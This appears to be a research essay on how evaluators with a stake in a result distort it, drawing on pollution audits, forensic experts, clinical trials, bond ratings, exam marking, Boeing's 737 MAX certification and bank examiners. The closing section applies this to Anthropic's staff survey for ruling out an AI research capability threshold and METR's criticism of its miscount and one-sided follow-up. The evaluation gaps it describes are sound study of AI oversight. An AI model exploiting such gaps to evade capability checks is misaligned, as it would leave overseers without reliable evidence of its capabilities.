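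The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The reduction came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings that met the limit hardly changed. This fits how the board punished offenders, since only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold. The size of the reduction is less certain than the change in reporting, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the usual system. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers give reasons to think those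 readings were genuine.

### Why nobody can say which part worked

Every plant in the new system got all the changes, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of them would work alone. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can keep the extra money or share it with the plant. If the colleges check the readings but the plant still picks the auditor, a reputation for leniency still helps the auditor get hired. Assigning auditors at random does little if the fee does not cover the cost of taking samples.

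Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants at the start of the second, when pay for accuracy began. The jump looks like an effect of the bonus, but the bonus started for all these plants at once, so anything else that changed for them then could have caused it. Under the usual system, auditors who had recently undergone a repeat reading became more accurate at other plants in that system, presumably because they realised that checks could happen there too. The risk of a check may therefore help even where the client chooses and pays the auditor, although the researchers call this evidence tentative.

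The 80% figure therefore doesn't show how much one part of the package, such as paying evaluators from a common fund, would achieve on its own in another industry.

The experiment also bears on whether evaluators with a stake misreport knowingly. Duflo and colleagues present it as a test of the claim by Bazerman and his co-authors that auditors with close ties to a client cannot be impartial. The same audit firms became much more honest when their incentives changed, which suggests that much of the false reporting was deliberate. But the new system also cut the tie between auditor and client, as Bazerman had recommended, so the result does not refute his claim. Pollution readings also leave little room for self-deception, because an auditor who never took a sample knows the reading is invented.

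According to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the study, the board approved random assignment, a fixed fee and repeat checks in 2012 and put them into force in January 2015. The researchers had warned that the effect might fade after two years, for instance if the people doing the checks began to collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

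### Taking a side and then trying to be neutral

Moore and colleagues studied questions on which honest people can disagree. Their first experiment used 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five cases for which American accounting rules gave no clear solution. Half read that the company in question had hired them, and half read that an outside investor had. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

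The difference is modest, and the auditors' own estimates of the correct figures did not differ significantly between the groups. But the groups differed only by a line of text. There was no real client, and nobody's fee depended on the answer. The auditors were also on their guard, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice.

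The second experiment tested whether people believe their own slanted judgements. In it, 112 members of the public, mostly young adults, worked in groups of four made up of a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. Everyone read the same material about a company for sale. After advising their clients, the advisers wrote a private appraisal that only the experimenter would see. They earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the value a panel of eight professors had put on the company, which was $14 million. A deliberate slant should have disappeared in these appraisals, but the sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

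Some of the advisers had received a flat $9 regardless of the price, yet they leaned towards their client too. The advisers knew that their role had affected them but badly underestimated by how much. Those on the buyers' side thought it had lowered their appraisals by $0.13 million on average, but their appraisals were $4.2 million below the professors'. In a third experiment, with another 112 people and flat fees throughout, 57% of the advisers bet that they had come within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% had.

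That third experiment also varied how well advisers knew their clients. Advisers who never met their client leaned by $1.4 million and those who did leaned by $3.5 million, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The second experiment was also small, with 56 advisers spread over two sides and three pay schemes, or about nine in each combination, so finding no effect of the pay scheme is only weak evidence that pay doesn't matter.

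A $3 bonus also gives people little reason to think hard. The advisers had already taken their client's side in public, and Moore and colleagues accept that the advisers may have stuck to their position to be consistent. That would be a problem for a laboratory theory of allegiance, but the same thing could happen in an organisation whose staff promote a product and then assess it. Unlike real auditors, nobody in the experiments risked punishment for fraud. The professors' $14 million figure is itself an opinion, but the gap of nearly $8 million between the two sides doesn't depend on it.

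### Expert witnesses with the same files

In American courts, each side can hire a psychologist or psychiatrist to assess how dangerous an offender is. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that most studies of partisanship among these experts rely on patterns in real cases, which cannot show why the experts favour the side that hired them. Lawyers look for experts who are likely to agree with them, as the Association for Psychological Science explains in *Predicting Sexual Crime*.

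Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, used deception to remove this selection. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts scored each offender on two established risk-assessment instruments. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, with differences of up to 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

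The 0.85 was the largest difference, and the paper claims an effect only among some experts. Because the study compared the two sides without a neutral group, it can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. It is still stronger evidence about professionals than the experiment with accountants, because the experts believed the job was real. They also had a standard scoring system to follow, which did not stop some of them from favouring their own side.

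The researchers later sent the participants their scores so they could compare themselves with the others. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts still didn't recognise their own bias.

### When assessors know who got the treatment

People who assess patients in a clinical trial may hope that the treatment works even if they have no client to please. To find out how much this matters, Hróbjartsson and his co-authors collected trials in which the same patients were assessed both by people who knew who had received the treatment and by people who did not. If they had compared blinded trials with unblinded ones, they might have attributed the benefits of good organisation to blinding, because trials that call themselves "double-blind" may also be larger and better run, as Hróbjartsson notes in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*.

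In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012), assessors answered yes-or-no questions that required judgement, such as whether a patient had improved. Assessors who knew which treatment a patient had received exaggerated its effect by 36% on average, measured as an odds ratio (the odds of the outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it).

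Hróbjartsson and colleagues traced the exaggeration to the misclassification of 3% of patients in the typical trial. An invented example shows how so few errors can have this effect. Suppose that 25 of 100 treated patients and 25 of 100 untreated patients recover, so the odds ratio is 1. If an assessor who hopes the treatment works counts three extra recoveries among the treated and misses three among the untreated, those six mistakes in 200 patients raise the odds ratio to 1.38.

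In the 12 trials with the necessary data, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on 78% of verdicts in the typical trial. Most of their disagreements must have cancelled out, and the small remainder that favoured one side produced the bias. A high rate of agreement between an interested assessor and a neutral one is therefore poor evidence that the interest did no harm, because the disagreements can still favour one side.

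The 2013 review covered 24 trials in which assessors rated patients on a scale. It also found that unblinded assessors produced "substantially biased effect sizes" when the scale was subjective, according to Medical Xpress' *Clinical trials with nonblinded outcome assessors have high observer bias* (2013). Both reviews concern subjective outcomes, so the 36% would be a poor estimate for objective measurements, such as whether a patient is still alive. The reviews also don't separate the effect of money from that of hope or professional pride.

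### Does it help to disclose the interest?

An organisation that can't blind or replace an evaluator who has a stake in the result can at least disclose that stake. *The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, describes disclosure as the one constant in policies on conflicts of interest. Disclosure takes little effort and lets everyone carry on as before.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make matters worse. In their experiment, people estimated the value of coins in jars with the help of advisers who had a better view, and some of the advisers earned more when the estimates were high. People who learned of this conflict did not discount the advice as much as they should have, and the advisers exaggerated more when the conflict was disclosed. According to the paper, advisers may feel that a warning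 gives them moral permission to exaggerate, and they may also exaggerate to offset the discounting they expect from the listener.

Whether disclosure hurts the listener depends on whether the adviser inflates the advice by more than the listener discounts it. Suppose a jar holds $10 and an adviser with a hidden interest says $12, which the listener believes. If disclosure leads the adviser to say $15 and the listener to subtract $2, the listener estimates $13 and is worse off than without disclosure. If the listener subtracts $4 instead, the estimate is $11 and the listener is better off.

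Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) followed this up in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* with studies of both the moral and the tactical explanation. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, again used jars of coins but let advisers build up a reputation. They also report that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, and add that disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, by contrast, competition among rating agencies makes ratings less reliable. The results differ because Deck and Tracy's clients choose advisers whose advice they will rely on themselves, so they want it to be accurate, while a company choosing a rating agency wants a high rating.

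Some laboratory studies have found that disclosure works. Cain and Banker (2020) review the disagreement in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* and report that feedback, sanctions and social norms reduced the harmful effects in some experiments. They doubt that the favourable results apply outside the laboratory, because disclosure worked best where the experiment made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. Someone who knows that an adviser is lying can ignore the advice, but a patient whose doctor sincerely recommends a slightly worse drug doesn't know how much to discount the recommendation. Cain has a stake in this dispute because it concerns his own earlier finding, but his argument fits the valuation experiments, in which advisers misjudged the size of their own bias.

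Disclosure is therefore most likely to help a reader who knows roughly how large the bias is, can find out later whether the advice was right, and can switch to another adviser. These limits don't justify keeping interests secret, because someone has to know about a conflict to remove it. A regulator who reads that an evaluator holds shares in a developer can ask for a different evaluator, an option the people guessing at coins did not have.

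### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat remedy depended on repeated, routine measurement. Auditors filed about 13,000 readings over the two years, and a second team could repeat any of them within days. Some AI results can be checked in the same way, since an outsider with the same model, tools and settings can rerun a set of hacking tasks. Random repeats and pay for accuracy could work for these results much as they did in Gujarat.

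Bonuses and fines for accuracy can't work for a verdict such as "the risk of catastrophe is very low", because nobody can measure the risk again to check it. Waiting doesn't help much either. A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 99% if the annual risk was 1 in 100 and 99.99% if it was 1 in 10,000, so an uneventful year is only slight evidence for the lower estimate.

Random assignment also needs enough interchangeable evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, all doing the same standard job. Few organisations can test the most capable AI models, and each has its own speciality. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs. This probably applies to AI evaluators, who have to learn a developer's systems before they can judge them. Accurate reports may also not be enough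 on their own, since only the Gujarat plants that faced severe penalties cleaned up.

The sizes of these effects can't be applied directly to a developer's employees. The stakes in the valuation experiments were a few dollars, while employees may have shares and careers at stake. But employees also know far more about their models than the advisers knew about the company they were valuing, and their colleagues may challenge a careless answer.

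An experimenter needs a known truth to measure accuracy but not to measure bias. Only the Gujarat study had anything close to one. The others compared people who differed in what they wanted or knew, and AI researchers could do the same.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Duflo and colleagues | An auditor's reading and a second reading at the same place | A developer's test result and an outsider's rerun |
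| Moore and colleagues | Appraisals by advisers to opposite sides | Risk grades from people who first argued for or against a model's release |
| Murrie and colleagues | Scores from experts who believed they worked for opposite sides | Verdicts on the same test logs from reviewers who believe that a developer, or a critic of it, hired them |
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues | Verdicts on the same patients with and without knowledge of the treatment | Marks for the same answers with and without knowledge of whose model wrote them |

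An experiment modelled on the forensic study would be the most informative for rule-outs. Suppose 40 qualified reviewers read the same logs, and 20 believe the developer hired them while the other 20 believe a critic did. If 14 of the first group and 7 of the second conclude that the model is below the threshold, the gap of 35 percentage points would be an estimate of how much allegiance affects such verdicts, even though nobody knows whether the model is dangerous. The estimate would be rough, with a margin of error of nearly 30 points either way. It would also be hard to find even 40 qualified reviewers who had not already heard about the model.

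## Records and case reports from other industries

Most industries have no experiment like the one in Gujarat, only records of the results when an interested party did the testing and when somebody else did. Comparing these results gives weaker evidence than an experiment, because people who pay for tests also choose what to test. A drug company won't pay for a large trial of a compound that it has seen do poorly in small ones. Suppose that 57% of the drugs companies take into large trials work, and 45% of those universities test do. Company trials would then favour the drug 1.27 times as often as university trials, even if everybody measured honestly.

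### Drugs and medical devices

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review from Cochrane, a network of researchers who review medical evidence, was last updated by Lundh and four colleagues in 2017. It collected 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with other studies. Together the papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as the others to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second. Only four papers covered harms, and the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies could be much more favourable on side effects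 or much less.

The reviewers also found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how researchers randomised patients, followed them up or selected outcomes to report, and sponsored studies more often had adequate blinding. Cochrane concludes that there is an industry bias that can't be explained by the standard quality checklists. One possible source is the choice of comparison, since a new drug looks better when tested against a less effective treatment. The paper *Negative pressure wound therapy* lists unsuitable comparisons, selective reporting and restrictions on publication among the practices that researchers have linked to sponsorship.

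But the gap could also come from companies honestly backing their most promising products. The Cochrane reviewers write that sponsorship "leads to" favourable results, but these records cannot establish that. Honest selection does not easily explain one of their findings, that conclusions agreed with the study's own results less often in sponsored studies (0.83 times as often as in others). Backing promising drugs would explain good results, but not why somebody would praise a drug more than its results justify. Only six papers measured this agreement.

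The effect doesn't appear everywhere. Eleven studies have looked for it in surgery, according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, and five found it. Only two of the eleven searched for trials systematically, and neither found the effect. A study that covers few trials can easily miss an effect this size, so the six negative studies don't refute the general figure of 1.27, but they are a reason not to apply it to every field.

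*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* provides more recent figures, from 409 industry-sponsored trials. When industry was the only funder, 92% of trials favoured its product, compared with 80% when it shared the cost. Results were favourable in 89% of trials with an available statistical analysis plan and 88% of those without one, so making the plan available seemed to matter little. Trials of drugs that work probably attract more citations, so these percentages are likely to be higher than in ordinary trials.

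A reviewer who checks only how well an AI developer ran its test will likewise miss any advantage the developer gained by choosing that test.

### Factory audits

Consumer brands have auditors check whether their suppliers' factories use child labour, underpay staff or lock fire exits. In 2012, weeks after auditors certified a factory in Pakistan, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, recount the disaster and analyse one large auditing company's records of 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared each factory with itself on different visits, which removes part of the selection problem because lasting differences between factories can't explain the results.

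The average audit listed 6.5 violations. Auditors listed 8% fewer when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did, a drop from 6.5 to 5.9. This effect is far smaller than in Gujarat. One reason may be that the Gujarat plants also chose their auditors, whereas here the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. The factories seem to have chosen the auditor in only a small share of cases, and excluding those did not change the result. So the 8% is roughly the effect of the factory paying the auditor without also choosing it.

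Auditors also listed 4% fewer violations when one of them had visited the factory before. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors look where they looked last time and grow friendly with the managers. Some auditing companies told them that sending the same person back could save time and money, which gives companies a reason to do it even if the audit is milder.

Training made more difference than either. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses listed about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. A graduate degree made no detectable difference. All-male teams listed the fewest violations, and mixed teams listed nearly half a violation more. Interviewees said that the workers, who are mostly women, talk more openly to female auditors. An organisation that worries only about who pays may therefore overlook a larger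 problem, which is whether its auditors know how to find violations.

Nobody knows how many violations each factory had, so an auditor who listed more of them could have been more accurate or just fussier. Payers and auditors also weren't randomly assigned. The company said it chose auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, and the researchers found no sign of a hidden pattern in several checks. But a factory might still have started paying for its own audits around the time it improved.

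### Bond ratings before and after the issuer paid

Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Standard and Poor's (S&P) charged the investors who read its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issue the bonds. Its rival Moody's had charged issuers since 1970. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) used the four years between the two switches as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. If the economy had simply improved, both agencies' ratings should have gone up.

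While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. This cut the issuer's borrowing cost by about 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year in 1974, which implies a bond of around $51 million. The published version, *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012), adds that S&P raised its ratings only where it could expect higher fees or where the issuer's credit was weaker. A general change in S&P's methods would be unlikely to affect only those ratings.

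In June 1975, less than a year after the switch, American regulators began to base capital requirements for banks and brokers on ratings from a few approved agencies, including Moody's and S&P. This complicates the interpretation because it gave issuers and investors a new reason to want high ratings. The change should have affected Moody's too, so comparing the two agencies accounts for it unless S&P responded more strongly than Moody's.

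Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, accepts that ratings rose but argues that the higher ratings were better. A company that pays an agency also has a contract with it and can show it private information. He found that more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher future profits. He also found that after the switch, these agencies became more accurate and quicker at predicting default than investor-paid agencies.

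The dispute is over whether the agency raised its ratings because it learned more about issuers or because it wanted to please them. The selective pattern that Jiang and his co-authors found fits both explanations, since an issuer with weak credit has the most to gain both from pressuring the agency and from disclosing more to it. Default rates are better evidence, and for this period they support Bonsall's view. The evidence on long relationships points the other way. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies that had been with their agency longer got better ratings than similar companies but did not default less. Investors seem to have noticed, because they demanded a discount on those companies' bonds.

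Changing who pays may also replace one conflict of interest with another. In the working paper *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want those yields but face capital rules that penalise low ratings, so they too gain from generous ratings.

Bonsall's argument is the best one for letting AI developers pay their evaluators, if payment buys access to information that an unpaid outsider would never see. Researchers can test the argument on bonds by checking whether paid evaluators' verdicts turn out to be more accurate, because bonds default often enough. Nobody can run that test for catastrophic AI risks.

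### Teachers who mark their own school's exams

People with a stake in a result can distort it just as much when no payment is involved. Pupils in New York State must pass the Regents exams in five core subjects to graduate from high school, and for many years teachers at the pupil's own school marked them. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, studied 1.6 million exams taken in New York City between 2004 and 2010. They had no second set of marks, so they looked at how the scores were distributed.

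On a large exam, the number of pupils at each score should form a smooth curve, with about as many on 64 as on 65. These exams had too few scores just below the pass marks of 55 and 65 and too many at or just above them. The researchers fitted a curve to the scores further from the pass marks and measured how far the actual counts near the pass marks departed from it. They estimated that teachers had lifted about 6% of all exams over a pass mark, including 44% of those that would otherwise have just missed it.

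The rules were partly responsible for this. Schools had to mark maths and science exams a second time if the score fell between 60 and 64, but not if it fell between 65 and 69. Re-marking only the failed exams raises the pass rate even when everyone marks honestly. Suppose a pupil deserves 63 and marking has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. She reaches 65 about 16% of the time if her exam is marked once, and 29% of the time if it is marked again after a fail.

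Dee and colleagues show that honest correction can't explain the whole pattern. The surplus maths and science scores were almost all exactly 55 or 65, as if markers had added just enough points for the pupil to pass. The city's younger pupils also took high-stakes tests, but the state marked those centrally, and their scores didn't bunch at the cutoffs.

Newspapers exposed the practice in February 2011, and that May the state banned the second marking. In 2012 the city had teachers from other schools mark some pilot schools' exams at central sites, and in 2013 it extended this to every school. The table gives the estimated share of near misses that teachers raised over the pass mark of 65.

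| June exams | Who marked, and how | Pilot schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Own school, with second marking of near misses | 73% | 62% |
| 2011 | Own school, second marking banned | 17% | 13% |
| 2012 | Pilot schools centrally, others as in 2011 | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013 | All schools centrally | about zero | about zero |

The city did not pick the pilot schools by lottery, but the researchers found no major differences between them and the other schools. The 2012 comparison is therefore good evidence that moving the marking elsewhere removed the problem that remained after the ban. Nobody tried central marking without the ban, so the effect of central marking alone is unknown.

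Pay and pressure explain little of this. In an experiment that offered schools up to $3,000 per staff member for meeting targets that included exam passes, teachers raised 41% of near-miss scores, compared with 44% in the comparison schools. The practice was also more common in 2001 and 2002, before the authorities began judging schools by these results. It varied with the particular group of teachers who marked a subject, and when a department's staff had completely changed, the earlier rate barely predicted the later one. The researchers conclude that many teachers wanted to spare pupils the consequences of a narrow fail.

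Raising pupils' scores out of kindness harmed some of them. A raised score increased the chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but reduced the chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10, apparently because pupils who should have failed moved on without learning the basics.

An AI company could still have this problem if its safety staff held no shares but wanted to spare their colleagues a delayed launch. Much like the second marking, double-checking every result above a capability threshold and none below it will lower a team's count of crossings, even if nobody lies. It is harder to find out whether developers' scores bunch below their thresholds, because the method needs thousands of scores near a threshold and AI companies publish a handful.

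### How Boeing's employees certified the 737 MAX

Statistical records show how much results shift on average, but not how the shift happens inside an organisation. The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX left behind unusually full documents. Two of these aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had certified the design, but Boeing employees had done much of the checking in its name. The arrangement worked in steps:

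1. American law lets the FAA delegate checks to private individuals. For decades it appointed engineers at the manufacturers, who drew their pay from the company but reported to the FAA.
2. From 2009 Boeing held an Organization Designation Authorization. The company itself now selected and managed the employees who acted for the FAA, and an FAA office supervised the unit as a whole.
3. For each new aircraft Boeing proposed how it would show that the design met the safety rules. The FAA decided which checks to keep and which to leave to the Boeing unit.
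4. Boeing's engineers did the tests and calculations, and the unit's representatives, who were also Boeing employees, decided for the FAA whether these satisfied the rules.
5. The FAA issued the certificate, which for the first 737 MAX it did on 8 March 2017.

The Boeing executive who ran the unit was also the company's vice-president for safety, security and compliance, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's staff investigated for 18 months and received about 600,000 pages of records. They blamed the crashes on mistaken engineering assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". They attributed the insufficient oversight to regulatory capture, meaning that the regulator had come to serve the company it regulated.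 JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure, a culture of concealment and conflicted representation among the report's main themes.

In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the committee made public, 39% of the representatives who answered perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review of 2019, a review by aviation authorities from several countries, also found signs of such pressure.

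The withheld information concerned MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down on the reading of a single sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds. One of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012 and judged the outcome catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. It also obtained the FAA's agreement to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a settlement with the Justice Department in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training pilots would need. (A jury later acquitted one of the two.)

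FAA staff, not Boeing's representatives, made the decision about training, but they depended on Boeing for the facts. So part of the failure involved a judgement the regulator had kept for itself. The FAA also sometimes overruled its own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. Taking judgement away from the company would not have solved either problem.

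### The case for delegation, and what the 2020 law changed

Boeing's engineers know more about a Boeing aircraft than any inspector could learn in the time available, and they can check a part on the day its design is finished. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the delegated work itself. Flying became far safer during the decades in which the FAA delegated checks, and a special committee set up by the Transportation Department concluded in January 2020 that the system was effective and should be kept.

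The House report can't refute this, because it covers one aircraft, chosen because it had crashed. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report already knowing about the crashes. The report also argues that if an aircraft that complied with the rules crashed twice, the rules must be at fault. That argument is persuasive about the rules, but it doesn't show how much of the fault lay in who applied them.

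In December 2020 Congress let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers' employees, but tried to protect the employees who do it. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act gave the FAA a say in each person a large manufacturer selects for its certification unit, and made the company liable to civil fines for interfering with the unit's work. It required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, and restricted the delegation of checks on new kinds of critical features until the FAA had reviewed the assumptions about how pilots would react. It also extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees.

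An expert panel set up by the act found in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit to leave managers fewer opportunities to interfere or retaliate. The panel found that some opportunities remained, particularly in decisions about salary and about whom to lay off first. Some employees still hesitated to raise concerns. The reform improved the arrangement but did not remove the basic conflict, because the company still controls the careers of the people who judge it.

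AI developers' self-assessment has the same advantages of knowledge, speed and cost. But Boeing's representatives applied detailed government rules, and the FAA could refuse a certificate, whereas an AI developer's staff mostly apply the company's own policy and report to its executives.

### Examiners who live at the bank

In banking, teams of government examiners from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency work inside the largest American banks all year. They have legal authority to demand internal documents, attend meetings and question staff. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI developer with nearly the same access as employees, to these examiners.

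Their access did not stop the financial crisis of 2008. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervised several of the largest banks, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why. In his 2009 report, based on interviews with New York Fed staff, Beim wrote that supervisors deferred too much to the banks, so they looked less hard for problems and pressed less hard on those they found. Examiners needed the banks' goodwill to get information quickly, which discouraged them from asking unwelcome questions. One employee claimed to have seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim also blamed the Fed's own culture, in which staff feared contradicting their superiors and the search for consensus weakened findings.

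Interviews after a disaster are weak evidence, since people who missed something have reason to blame the culture, but a later dispute fits what the interviewees described. The New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner at Goldman Sachs, in 2012 after seven months. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding that the bank had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. She had secretly recorded 46 hours of conversations, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of them in 2014. The New York Fed denied her account, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding who was right.

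Working on site does not guarantee that examiners are well informed, either. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades in its London office while dozens of resident examiners worked at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left the examiners poorly informed about the portfolio, and that they had not followed up on the warning signs they did receive.

Better measurements exist for smaller banks. Federal and state examiners alternate at many state-chartered banks on a preset schedule, so both rate the same bank. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. These were not resident teams, and the gap may reflect skill or concern for the local economy as well as closeness to the bank. Still, it shows that two groups of government employees with the same powers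 and rating scale can differ widely in their ratings.

After the crisis, the Federal Reserve gave a central committee more power over the largest banks and relied more on reviews in which several banks answered the same questions. This weakens a single team's attachment to its bank, because colleagues who have never met the bank's managers can compare the bank's answers with those of others. The reforms did not end supervisors' reluctance to act. Silicon Valley Bank, which was smaller than the very large banks Beim had been asked about, had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023. According to the Federal Reserve's review, supervisors had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but had not done enough to make it fix them quickly.

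## AI developers' reliance on their own staff's assessments

In February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on its own employees' opinions to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the job of a junior AI researcher. Unlike bank examiners, who don't work for the banks they examine, these employees were assessing their own company's model. Anthropic had automated tests for this question, but its models had become too capable for the tests to be informative.

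### How opinions replaced test scores

A model that could do a researcher's job could help build its successor, which might be even better at building the next one. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy therefore set a capability threshold at the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Testing this directly would have meant employing the model as a researcher for months, so the company used short tasks instead. In one task, the model tries to speed up a slow program for training a small language model. Anthropic estimated that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. According to the system cards, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) made it about 3 times as fast, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) about 16 times, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) about 34 times.

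A score below fourfold was useful evidence that a model couldn't do a researcher's job, which requires being able to do a day's work. A score far above fourfold is much weaker evidence that a model can do the job, because a researcher also has to choose what to work on and notice when a result looks wrong.

Anthropic had also asked its staff about models before Opus 4.6. Four researchers gave their opinion on Opus 4, seven on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and 18 on Opus 4.5, and none thought the model could replace a junior colleague. Staff opinion only confirmed what the tests already suggested for Opus 4, but it had become the main evidence by Opus 4.6.

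AI developers have good reason to ask their own staff whether a model could do the staff's jobs. Staff know what the work involves, and every day they see the model fail at parts of it in ways that no benchmark records. But they also work for the company that would have to tighten its safeguards if they said the model could do their jobs.

### The Claude Opus 4.6 survey

The 16 respondents filled in a form titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 (AI Safety Level 4) is one of the levels Anthropic uses to grade its safeguards. Respondents read at the start of the form that it was one of the company's main inputs for ruling that level "out or in". The decisive question was whether the model could be a drop-in replacement for an L4 (Anthropic's grade for an entry-level researcher) within three months, with modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. The lowest available answer was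 "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Eleven people chose that answer. Anthropic sent direct messages to each of the five who chose something else, and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then wrote in its February risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It later told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The company had counted this person with the rest because they were "clearly answering something different". METR thought it more accurate to report that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

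In its original review, published in May 2026, METR rated both the miscounted answer and the limited choice of answers as significant issues. An employee who put the chance at 45% had to tick the same box as one who put it at one in a thousand. Even if all 16 employees had ticked that box, the result would have been compatible with any risk between zero and 50%, and asking more employees would not have narrowed the range. Anthropic wanted to conclude that the risk of catastrophe was "very low", but employees could not use the form to say that the chance of the capability was very low.

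Anthropic also followed up only with the five employees whose answers implied more risk, much as New York's schools re-marked narrow fails but not narrow passes. METR worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. Anthropic's explanation was that several of the five had misunderstood which threshold the question meant. If so, some of the other eleven may have misunderstood it too, perhaps by imagining a harder one.

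METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five. That finding deserves some weight because METR was otherwise critical, but METR saw only summaries of the conversations, not the messages themselves.

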